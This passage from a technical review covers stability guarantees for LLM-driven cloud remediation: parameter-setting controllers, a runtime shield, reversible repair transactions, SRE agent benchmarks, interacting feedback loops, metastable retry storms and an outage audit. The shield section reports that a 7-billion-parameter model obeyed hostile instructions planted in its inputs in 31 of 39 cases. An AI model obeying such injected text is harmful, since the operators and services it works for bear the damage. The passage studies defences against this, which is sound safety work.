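Du and Chan avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the language model out of the fast loop. A conventional controller with a stability proof acts every few seconds or faster. The language model, called perhaps once a minute, only sets that controller's parameters θ, such as a target, a limit or a gain. Between calls, the controller keeps the last values it received. Control engineers already know how to analyse most of the resulting problems, because they can treat a slow answer as a delay and a failed call as a lost message.

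A wrong answer becomes a disturbance. Du and Chan write the parameters set at call k as

θ(tₖ) = θ\*(tₖ) + e(tₖ),

where θ\* is the ideal choice and e is the model's error. They assume that large errors are rare, so that P(‖e‖ > ε) is at most some known function of ε. If the controller's action changes by at most L for each unit of change in θ, the error changes the action by at most L‖e‖. Suppose the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable. The deviation should then end up within a limit that depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls.

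For example, let the language model set the target number of replicas while the fast loop closes half the gap in each cycle. If the right target is 100 and the model's answer is always within 5 of it, the deviation x from 100 satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ |x(0)| + 5.

The service settles within five replicas of the right number, whichever model the operator uses. An operator can also enforce the assumption by clipping every answer to a fixed range. Without clipping, the assumption only describes how often answers fall within that range. If one answer in a thousand sets a target below 80 and the operator calls the model every minute, the service receives such a target about 1.4 times a day, and each one lasts for six cycles.

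Du and Chan call this result "a design template, not a theorem", because each method needs its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of calls. They say the field's central open problem is the lack of stability proofs for loops that contain a language model.

The template fails when the model's output is a command. Suppose the correct command is "restart the database" and the model outputs "delete the database". To use the bound, an engineer needs a number for ‖e‖, but commands have no natural scale of distance, and counting changed words gives no useful L. The engineer could assign the deletion a very large distance, but the resulting limit on the deviation would be wide enough to permit the loss of the database. Input-to-state stability also requires deviations to fade once the disturbance stops, and a deleted database doesn't come back. The approach therefore suits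 agents that set numbers within a fixed range, while agents that issue commands need a guarantee that doesn't depend on their errors being small.

### A shield over a finite model

Baheri and Wei (2026) offer such a guarantee in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*. They place a shield between the agent and the system. The shield lists the commands the agent may run in each state of a finite model.

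To build the model, engineers choose a few yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the agent has write access, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has already run. Their values replace the transcript as the state, so three predicates give at most eight states. Engineers also sort the possible commands into a finite list of types, including HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task.

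*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, compares two ways to limit what an agent can do, typed interfaces and lists of forbidden commands. A typed interface can make whole classes of damaging actions impossible to express, while a blocklist covers only commands that have already caused trouble. But a typed interface also rules out legitimate configurations that its designers didn't foresee. The benchmark's runs don't show which design is safer, because the network kept customers isolated and no agent damaged a neighbour under either one.

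#### From logs to a certificate

The shield's probabilities come from logs of past tasks. Each combination of a state and an action forms a row, and the logs show how often each outcome followed it. These shares are only estimates, so Baheri and Wei surround each one with a confidence set of radius

r = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) R / δ ) ).

Here n is the number of observations used for the row, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of rows with more than one possible outcome, and δ the accepted probability that at least one of the sets excludes the true probabilities. With two outcomes, 15 rows and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 600, or about 6.4. The radius is about 0.36 with 100 observations and 0.057 with 4,000.

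The radius limits the sum of the absolute errors over all outcomes. With two outcomes, the errors are equal and opposite, so the true probability of the bad outcome can exceed its estimate by at most half the radius, which is 0.18 with 100 observations and 0.028 with 4,000.

The number n must not depend on the data. The agent that produced the logs chose its actions in response to earlier outcomes, so the number of observations in a row may be related to their outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n in advance, use the first n observations in each row and discard the rest. If a row has fewer than n, its confidence set includes every probability, so the calculation allows any outcome on the engineers' list to have a probability as high as 1.

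The last step computes the risk. Let Hⱼ(s) be the highest probability of harm within j further actions from state s. It is 1 in harmful states and 0 after HALT. In every other state,

Hⱼ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) Hⱼ₋₁(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set for the row and q assigns a probability to each next state s′. The calculation assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the true probabilities are the worst ones consistent with the logs. If the risk from the starting state exceeds the budget, the program forbids one action after another until it no longer does, starting where possible with actions that the task rarely needs.

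With confidence 1 − δ, the result holds for every controller that takes only permitted actions. An operator can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the system, the predicates and the agent's permissions stay the same.

Counting outcomes in logs alone gives weak guarantees against rare harm. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 restarts of a database without any data loss, but engineers list data loss as a possible outcome. The worst case consistent with the logs is a 2.8% probability of data loss per restart, so an agent allowed to restart the database ten times has a certified risk of 25%. Lowering that certified risk to 5% would take about 122,000 restarts without data loss. Certifying a risk close to zero therefore depends mainly on the engineers' lists of what each command can do, and the guarantee is invalid if a list omits a possible outcome.

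#### Tests of the shield

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system where an agent had to make an authorised change to production files. They built five filters from logs of 4,000 tasks by a competent agent that had never taken a dangerous route. A hostile controller then tried to cause harm through each filter.

| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by the hostile controller | State–action pairs forbidden |
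|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Covers only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The naive model in the first row certified zero risk and failed every time. The logs contained no dangerous actions, so the model gave harm a probability of zero and blocked no actions. The shield treats an action missing from the logs as possibly harmful if harm is on its list of outcomes, so it blocked the dangerous routes even though the logs contained no accidents.

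The researchers then tested the same shield with seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small open models each run at two settings of randomness. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 tasks did, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. In some tasks, the material the model read contained hostile instructions. Without the shield, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed them in 31 of 39 cases. The shield prevented the harm in all of them and left the model's overall success rate at 55.3%.

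Blocking a forbidden call can help an agent finish its task. One model with 3 billion parameters kept changing permissions before obtaining confirmation. When the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, the model obtained the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model, at its less random setting, always began with a forbidden call and never completed the task.

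The file system had five commands besides HALT, far fewer than a cloud service has. The shield also forbids much more when chance, as well as a bad choice, can cause harm. In a grid world where moves sometimes slipped sideways, it forbade 50.5% of state–action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used all the observations. The certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

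#### When the predicates leave something out

The proof assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A predicate such as "a backup exists" could violate this assumption, because it is true of both a tested backup and a corrupt one.

Baheri and Wei check the assumption by comparing outcomes in the same row after different previous states. They found no significant difference in any of the 15 file-system rows with enough data. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, four of the seven testable rows failed. They note that the test can refute a predicate set but never certify one. It covers only rows that the logs contain, and it misses any influence that the previous state doesn't reveal. When they included the previous action in the comparison, no row of the grid had enough data.

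If earlier history can shift a row's outcome probabilities by a total of η, the certified risk over T actions rises by up to Tη/2. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08, well within what chance would produce. If it were real, the risk over ten actions could rise by as much as 0.4, eight times the 5% budget. The test is therefore too coarse to rule out shifts that would exceed the budget.

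The assumption that HALT is always safe is more reasonable for editing files than for repairing an outage, because stopping leaves a failed service down, and stopping halfway through a database migration may be worse than finishing it. Under this assumption, a shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero even though it repairs nothing.

Predicates also protect only what engineers thought to specify. In He and Yu's example, the shield could have saved the restore points only if a predicate had identified them. He and Yu instead send each proposed change, with the evidence behind it, to a panel of language models with different training and roles. In their test scenarios, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, compared with 0.3% for the panel, which took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. They don't claim to prove safety, and they warn that models with similar training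 can make the same mistake together. A panel can still catch hazards that no predicate covers, so it is a reasonable second check behind a shield.

### Repairs that can be undone

An operator can also let the agent experiment, provided that every failed experiment is reversible. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system on this principle. Language-model agents detect the failure, diagnose it and try repairs, and a simple program reverses the repairs that don't help. The system scores the severity of a state s as

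μ(s) = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service commitments + w₃ · unhealthy machines,

with positive weights, and treats a total outage as infinitely severe. Each repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. The agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs the commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the program undoes them all.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting property *transactional no-regression*. If the failure starts with severity b, no state between transactions has severity above b. The proof goes step by step: reading changes nothing, a repair that stays in place doesn't raise severity, and undoing a repair restores the state before it. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, and that each transaction has a limited length.

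Severity behaves here like a Lyapunov function that never rises but need not fall. An agent that did nothing would also meet this condition, so the proof doesn't show that the service recovers.

The limit b also doesn't apply during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, the agent installs a faulty software image, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Users experience the peak severity of 30, although other agents in the system never see it.

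The proof also leaves out disturbances. If a machine fails while the agent is reading logs, severity can exceed b even though the agent has changed nothing. Disturbances can also distort the comparison. A repair that adds three points of severity will pass if a fall in traffic removes five at the same time.

Exact undo is realistic for configuration. Kubernetes stores the requested state of each component, so the program can restore the old record and let the ordinary control loops return the component to that state. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. But configuration is only part of the state. Suppose a failed repair restarts 50 of the 100 replicas in the toy service. Undoing it restores the settings but not the contents of the caches. At the cold-cache speed assumed earlier,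 the fleet can't keep up with 8,000 requests per second, so the service is overloaded even though the undo formally succeeded.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and effects outside the system may need more than a rollback, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The severity score might not reveal such a miss. For example, a transaction that deletes the restore points could pass because it needn't trigger any alert. Undo makes ordinary configuration changes safe to try, and a shield can complement it by blocking the commands that undo can't reverse.

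Undoing failed attempts also made the agent better at repairs. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into a running test system. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems, compared with 6 for the next best agent. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo failed attempts, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that a failed repair leaves the system harder to fix.

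### Harmless is not the same as competent

A shield or an undo rule can limit harm even if the agent is very bad at repairs. Neither shows whether the agent can fix anything, and so far only tests address that.

Scores have risen quickly. In *ITBench*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that agents resolved 11.4% of the benchmark's reliability scenarios. STRATUS later solved 9 of its 18 repair problems, but eight of those solutions relied on a quirk of the benchmark, where restarting the affected component removed the injected fault. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not work on faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration.

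Newer benchmarks are harder to satisfy this way. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench with new ones, including hardware faults and metastable failures, and checks that both the fault and its effects are gone. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps traffic running after the repair, restarts the service or triggers the fault again. It also fails any agent that damaged data or exceeded its assigned scope. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 faults in an hour, so about six are active at once.

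| Test | Best share repaired | Best performer |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab and ITBench problems, as rerun by Clark and colleagues | 83.3% | STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| New kinds of failure in the same benchmark | 76.9% | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Single incidents with a safety check (Fu and colleagues) | 64.3% of attempts | Best of ten agent configurations |
| Continuous overlapping faults (Tian and colleagues) | 2.4% | A fixed rule book without a language model |

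The last figure partly reflects the test's conditions. Tian and colleagues gave each agent 110 seconds per turn and less than $8 per run, and the faults cleared on their own after four to twelve minutes. Agents often identified the right cause but acted too late. The agents' best overall score, which also credits grouping alerts and finding causes, was 41.3 out of 100.

A successful repair is weak evidence that the agent understood the failure. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents fixed 22% to 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, often by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy. On the new kinds of failure, the best agent both diagnosed and repaired fewer than half. No agent identified both interacting causes in any metastable failure. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a valid repair either. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents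 received an invalid recovery action. In another study they cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

Tian and colleagues replayed the same faults without intervention and found that seven of their 19 configurations, including the rule book, degraded more traffic than doing nothing. In the worst case, users met 50% more failed or slow requests. One of the seven exceeded the no-intervention baseline by less than 1%, which may be chance, and doing nothing causes less harm when faults end by themselves. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, so the added damage came entirely from commands that the rules allowed.

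An undo rule like the one in STRATUS targets this kind of damage, but overlapping faults make its comparison of severity before and after a repair unreliable. With six faults starting and ending independently, severity may rise after a good repair and fall after a bad one. Operators have little experience from real services to judge how well such safeguards work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of this research, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

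## Combining several stable loops on one system

A stability certificate covers one loop and treats everything else as part of the model or as a disturbance. But a cloud service runs many loops at once. A load balancer removes slow replicas, an autoscaler adds capacity, clients retry failed requests, and an agent may be restarting a database. Loops that are each stable when the others are held fixed can be unstable together.

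### Loops that take turns

Two versions of a controller can each be stable and still make backlogs grow if training switches between them at every step. Two repair loops that take turns can do the same. Let a and b be the backlogs of two services. At each step, loop A clears half of each backlog, but some of the second service's work moves to the first, where retries multiply it:

(a, b) → (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b).

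Loop B does the reverse:

(a, b) → (0.5a, 2a + 0.5b).

Each loop is stable by itself. Starting from backlogs of (0, 1), loop A alone produces (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.06), and both backlogs keep shrinking. If the two loops alternate, the second service's backlog grows from 1 to 4.25 after two steps and to 19 after four.

In matrix form, loop A is [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and loop B is its transpose. Each matrix has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, so each loop is stable. Their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so alternating them multiplies some states by 4.49 every two steps. Either loop can increase the total backlog before reducing it, and an early switch interrupts the reduction. Longer turns solve the problem:

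| Steps in each turn | Largest growth factor over one turn of each loop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

Control engineers call the minimum time between switches the *dwell time*. Five steps are enough here, even if the turns vary in length, because the size of the deviation, √(a² + b²), falls by at least 37% over any turn of at least five steps. It can slightly more than double during the turn.

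A certifier can also find a sufficient dwell time from the loops' Lyapunov functions. Suppose the active loop reduces its own function to at most a fraction q at each step, and the next loop's function is never more than μ times the current one. A turn of τ steps then reduces the deviation if

μ qᵗ < 1, with t = τ.

For the two backlogs, V = a² + 64b² works for loop A and V = 64a² + b² works for loop B, with q = 0.41 and μ = 64. The product μqⁿ is 1.8 for four steps and 0.74 for five, so this method also gives five.

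Operators already use cooldown periods, which are waiting times after a repair. With ten-second steps, the calculation gives a minimum of 50 seconds between switches. The cooldown has to apply to both loops together, because if each waits only after its own repairs, the other can still intervene too early. The calculation is also valid only if the active loop keeps working during its turn. A cooldown in which nothing acts helps only if the service settles by itself, which an overloaded service does not. A long cooldown also delays the response to a new fault that only the other loop can repair.

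### Loops that act at the same time

Most loops on a live system don't take turns. Let x be the capacity shortfall of a group of web servers and y that of their database. Each loop halves its own shortfall, but each shortfall adds to the other:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.4y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.55x(t)

If y stayed at 10, x would settle at 8, so the gain from y to x is 0.8. If x stayed at 10, y would settle at 11, so the gain from x to y is 1.1. Two input-to-state stable loops are also input-to-state stable in combination if the product of their gains is below 1 (the *small-gain theorem*). Here the product is 0.88. A deviation of 10 in x leads to at most 11 in y, which leads back to at most 8.8 in x, so each trip round the cycle shrinks the deviation.

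If 0.55 is replaced with 0.75, the second gain rises to 1.5 and the product to 1.2. A deviation of 10 then leads to 15, and that leads to 12. Each loop still halves its own shortfall, but together the shortfalls grow by about 5% per step.

A system that narrowly passes the test may still perform poorly. With a product of 0.88, a lasting disturbance that would cause a shortfall of 1 in x on its own eventually causes a shortfall of 8.3. Failing the test also does not prove instability, because the test ignores signs. If a database shortfall reduced the web shortfall, changing the 0.4 to −0.4, gains of 0.8 and 1.5 would still fail the test, but the combined deviation would shrink by about 26% per step in the long run.

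The small-gain theorem still holds when there are delays between loops, because a delay doesn't make an effect larger. But a delay inside a loop can make that loop unstable or raise its gain. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) gives a small-gain condition for any number of subsystems, each with its own Lyapunov function.

### Neural certificates for networks

Small-gain conditions also reduce the cost of verification. Instead of one Lyapunov function with hundreds of variables, a certifier can use a small one for each part of the system. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, train a neural Lyapunov function Vᵢ and a controller for each part i. Whenever

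Vᵢ ≥ χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j,

Let Vᵢ measure the deviation of part i of the network. Vᵢ must fall whenever it exceeds χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) for every other part j, where χᵢⱼ is a gain function that always returns less than its input. The part with the largest V always meets this condition, so the largest deviation in the network keeps falling.

As written, the condition requires every link's gain to be below 1, so the pair 0.8 and 1.1 would fail. Measuring the database shortfall in units 1.2 times as large solves this by changing the gains to 0.96 and 0.92. With gains of 0.8 and 1.5, no choice of units brings both below 1.

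Zhang and colleagues trained controllers for simulated networks of up to 100 parts. They also proved that a certificate for a small network also holds for a larger one with the same structure. For example, a certificate for five trucks driving in a line holds for any longer line, because every truck in the middle has the same equations and the same two kinds of neighbour.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, require a bound on deviations that doesn't grow with the number of parts. Each part must satisfy

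Vᵢ(t+1) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(t) + ψ ‖dᵢ(t)‖,

where the sum runs over the part and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance, and the gains γᵢⱼ for each part add up to at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and no disturbance, the largest V falls by at least 10% per step. If engineers have learned the equations from data, the right-hand side must be smaller by a margin that covers the model error. The paper also shows when a new part can join without a fresh check of the old ones: the old parts must not depend on it. That holds for a truck that joins the back of a line in which each driver watches only the truck ahead. It doesn't hold for a remediation controller, whose purpose is to affect the services it measures.

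Late information from neighbours makes the proof harder, because the next state then depends on old values. In *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) therefore require a part's V to decrease only when no recent V in its neighbourhood exceeded p times the part's current V, for some p > 1. They check one representative of each kind of part and only the histories the system can reach. Verification took 385 seconds for a line of 10 vehicles and 377 seconds for a line of 50. Without reusing results between similar parts, 10 vehicles took 4,753 seconds and 50 didn't finish within five hours.

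All three papers tested their methods on vehicle lines, drone formations and power systems, not on computing infrastructure. The method for delays also assumes that each part measures its own state immediately, but health checks report failures late. Reuse is also harder behind a load balancer, because each replica's load depends on every other replica, so adding one changes every replica's neighbourhood. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) addresses neighbourhoods that change over time. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) combines barrier certificates for individual parts, but needs the network to be monotone, meaning roughly that a larger backlog now never leads to a smaller one later. A loop that rejects requests when a queue gets long can break that condition.

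### Retry storms

Client retries also form a feedback loop. A client that gets no answer in time resends its request in case the message was lost. Few requests time out while queues are short, but most do once queues are long, so the loop's gain varies too much to be described by a single value. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries helped to sustain more than half of the failures.

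*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) analyses a server that can answer 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5. Clients retry up to three times if they get no answer within 9 seconds. In the simulation, arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue was still full and the server was doing almost no useful work.

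The same queue without retries is stable. It shrinks by 0.5 requests per second on average, so a backlog of 100 clears in about 200 seconds. With retries, a new request with 90 others ahead of it waits about nine seconds, so timeouts are common at that queue length. One retry every two seconds uses up the spare capacity. The paper gives three different values for the tipping point: about 65, 75 and 100 waiting requests.

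Throttling arrivals to 8 per second restores the service. Alvaro and colleagues model the system as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The state is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. The model allows at most 20 requests to wait for a retry, and by its formulas these add at most 1.7 requests per second. That is more than the spare capacity of 0.5 per second at the normal load but less than the 2 per second available after throttling. Real clients have no such cap, so an operator may have to throttle much harder.

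#### How long recovery takes

Alvaro and colleagues proved that, in their model, even a full queue eventually empties with probability 1. The retry storm therefore meets the usual definition of a stable queue, which requires only a finite average return time and, like asymptotic stability, sets no limit on how long recovery can take.

They define metastability through *escape probabilities* between two chosen states, such as an empty queue and a full one. The escape probability of the full state is the chance that the system, after leaving it, reaches the empty state before returning. If that chance is one in a thousand, the queue refills about a thousand times before it empties. The system is metastable if both escape probabilities are tiny compared with the chance that the system, starting from any other state, reaches one of the two before returning to where it started. A queue without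 retries has only one attracting state, which is empty if capacity exceeds load and full otherwise.

The paper calculates the average recovery time by solving a set of linear equations. In the example, this time rises sharply once the queue's size limit exceeds about 75. The equations become numerically unreliable close to metastability, so the paper also uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates. One eigenvalue is always zero. If a second is close to zero, the system has another state in which it stays for a long time, roughly the inverse of that eigenvalue's magnitude. If the magnitude is 0.0001 per second, for example, recovery takes about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

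In another example, two servers in series receive one request every two seconds, well below the 2.8 per second that the second server can answer. The calculated mixing time, which is how long the starting state continues to matter, was 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, even though a plot of the system's most likely movements looked stable at first glance.

These predictions depend on calibration. To match the simulator's average behaviour, Alvaro and colleagues had to change the model's arrival rate from 9.5 to 9.43 and its timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds. The simulator is itself a simplification, so *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a series of tools. The Markov model takes seconds, simulation takes minutes, and emulation on real infrastructure takes hours. In one comparison, the share of retries after the load spike was 20% higher in the emulation than in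 the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, write that service operators get little practical value from any of these predictions until stress tests on the real system confirm them.

In their example, a retry storm can also persist when new requests use only half of a server's capacity. The server can answer 10 requests per second and normally receives 5, with a 5-second timeout and five retries. After a ten-minute spike to 15 requests per second, it stayed overloaded if its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the queue could hold only 35. A full queue of 35 clears in about 3.5 seconds, which is within the timeout, while a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds. The shorter queue rejects more requests during the spike, but the requests it accepts usually get an answer in time.

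### Metastable faults

Retries are only one way a degraded state can sustain itself. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as queues that pass units of work to each other in rounds. It proves that a metastable state requires feedback, meaning that some quantity depends, directly or indirectly, on its own earlier value.

In their smallest example, a server handles three requests per round and its queue holds ten. Clients send up to three retries per round when more than four requests are waiting. Their equations imply that a single burst of nine requests clears within a few rounds. After a burst of ten, the queue settles at seven even if no new requests arrive, because the server handles three requests and clients send three retries in every round.

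If we remove the retries, the queue's length still depends on its previous length, but the queue always recovers. Feedback alone therefore doesn't prevent recovery, so a certifier needs a more specific test than whether feedback is present. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides one.

One way to analyze combined loops is to give each component a *potential function*, which is zero in the component's good states and positive elsewhere. The component's own actions must never raise it. For a server, the potential can be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can handle in one step. For the clients' retry software, it can be the number of unanswered requests above a threshold. Each component must reach zero potential when its surroundings behave well, and the components must be able to settle together. A potential function resembles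 a Lyapunov function, but it may stay constant, and other components can raise it.

An action is *destabilising* if, in some state, it raises another component's potential or fails to lower that potential when it is positive. A retry can increase the server's overload. The server may spend a step answering retries of requests it has already answered, which does not reduce the number of unanswered requests. These two actions form a cycle, which the paper calls a *metastable fault*.

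The main theorem is that a metastable failure requires such a cycle. Without one, at least one component has no neighbour that can destabilise it, so its potential falls to zero and stays there. That component is then part of the well-behaved surroundings of the remaining components. The same argument applies to the next component, and so on until all have settled.

This makes a pairwise check possible. A certifier tests which of each component's actions can destabilise each neighbour, then looks for a cycle among the results. Ten components with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states. The pairwise check covers only 90 ordered pairs with 10,000 combinations each, and a program called a model checker can go through them.

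The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Every component has a suitable potential function. Whether all systems that recover by themselves have one is an open question.
- Actions that happen at the same time have the same effect as if they had happened one after another.
- Every component keeps acting, and the outside disturbance eventually ends.
- The certifier knows every link between components. In one incident that the paper cites, a failed air conditioner made a processor overheat, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. The load balancer took the machine for an idle one and sent it more work, which heated it again. A diagram that left out temperature would not have shown this cycle.
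- A potential that keeps falling reaches zero. This is true of whole-number counts, but a potential that can take any value might fall by ever smaller amounts and never get there.

The theorem also does not limit how long recovery can take. The check is cautious because it treats an action as destabilising even when that action leaves a neighbour's positive potential unchanged. Many healthy systems will therefore contain a fault by this standard. As with the small-gain test, a failure calls for a closer look, although passing is strong evidence of stability.

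A fault leads to a failure only if destabilising actions keep getting ahead of stabilising ones. Operators can often prevent this by changing the order of events instead of rejecting load. In the retry storm, the server can answer original requests before retries, or clients can double their waiting time after every attempt. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also note that the proofs for eventually stable reconciliation exclude metastability by assuming that other components stop interfering for long enough.

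### A cluster manager that oscillated

One of the paper's cases comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of worker machines active. Each active worker sent the manager regular signals called heartbeats. If a worker's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that worker to sleep and woke an idle one.

After several workers crashed, the rest became overloaded, and some were too busy to send heartbeats. The manager put those workers to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake. The remaining workers then had even more to do and missed heartbeats too. When the replacements arrived, most of the others were asleep, so the new workers were soon overloaded as well. The number of active workers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

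The manager and the workers each behaved reasonably. Waking a worker is stabilising and putting one to sleep is destabilising, but sleep took effect first. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager so that it delays the sleep command. The delay must satisfy

sleep delay > wake-up time + heartbeat timeout.

For example, if waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. Waiting 61 seconds would protect one replacement, but another worker may have timed out up to 10 seconds later, and its replacement would still be waking.

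The redesigned manager also tracks workers that are waking up, awaiting sleep, or unresponsive with no replacement available, so it does not send a wake-up command to a worker that is already active. The proof shows that enough workers are always active or becoming active, so the number of active workers eventually reaches the minimum. Overload then ends, heartbeats resume, and nothing triggers further sleep commands.

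Delaying the destabilising command until the stabilising ones had taken effect was enough, and the designers didn't need to know that overloaded workers miss heartbeats. But the proof assumes that the minimum number of workers is enough to prevent overload, that overload ends as soon as the service reaches that number, that crashes eventually stop, and that the wake-up time has a reliable upper limit. The paper proves the new design correct for a model of the incident but doesn't report using it in production.

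### When a learned controller joins the cycle

Retraining can make the whole system unstable even if the learned loop is still stable by itself. In the example of web servers and a database with gains of 0.8 and 1.1, a learned controller might manage the database and, after retraining, correct 35% of the database shortfall per step instead of 50%. The database loop would still converge by itself, but a web shortfall of 10 would now cause a database shortfall of 15.7. That makes the database gain 1.57 and the product of the two gains 1.26, so both shortfalls would grow by about 5% per step when the loops run together.

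An operator can avoid rechecking the whole system after every update by giving each loop a gain limit. If the web loop's gain is at most 0.8 and the database loop's limit is 1.2, the product of the two gains is at most 0.96. The certifier then only has to show that each new version corrects at least 46% of the database shortfall per step. A neural-network verifier can check this, or designers can build it into the network as a limit on its slope. The gain limit must hold in every state in the certified region, since a loop with an average gain of 1.1 could still exceed 1.2 during an overload.

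The pairwise check needs a potential that the controller's own actions never raise. A policy trained for high reward may break this rule by taking a few bad steps to get a better result later. A safety filter can block such steps but may also block useful repairs. Alternatively, a certifier can assume that the controller may take any permitted action in any state, as in Baheri and Wei's shield. The resulting check remains valid after retraining, but a single destabilising command on the permitted list can complete a cycle.

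A learned controller can also add links that are missing from the system diagram. A hand-written autoscaler might use only processor load, while a trained one might receive 50 measurements from a dozen services, and any of those services could influence its actions. The certifier has to include each link unless a test of the network shows that the input has no effect.

If a language-model agent chooses which worker to wake, its response time also counts towards the wake-up time. When responses can take up to two minutes, the minimum sleep delay in the earlier example rises from 70 to 190 seconds. If the agent sometimes fails to respond at all, no delay is long enough, so a simpler rule has to choose the worker once a deadline passes.

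## Checking guarantees against recorded outages

Every guarantee described so far depends on premises about the live system, such as a limit on how late a measurement can be. No one can prove mathematically that these premises hold, but a certifier can use records of past outages to see how they fail. The certifier can audit a guarantee by listing its premises and checking which of them would have been false in each recorded outage.

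### Writing the list

Suppose a proof shows that the replica service recovers from any shortfall of up to 20. It needs at least these premises:

- The count of healthy replicas is at most 30 seconds old when the loop acts on it.
- A replica that fails its health check is really broken.
- At most 10 replicas fail per cycle.
- A replacement starts when the loop orders one.
- Each working replica can answer 100 requests per second.
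- No other loop removes replicas during the repair.

Each premise is specific enough for an outage record to contradict it, unlike "measurements are reliable". For each outage, a certifier can mark each premise true, false or not stated, but shouldn't count "not stated" as true. Writing the list before reading about outages helps avoid including only the premises that the last outage broke.

A false premise doesn't mean that the loop would have failed, only that the proof no longer says anything about it.

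### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes an outage that began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 PM the next day. The summary is useful for an audit because it explains in detail how several automated loops failed one after another.

#### A check that went stale

DNS translates internet names into addresses, and programs use it to find DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so the system keeps working if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

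That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it kept retrying its updates, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its much older one, because its check had passed long before. The clean-up deleted this older plan too, which removed every address from the region's main DynamoDB record.

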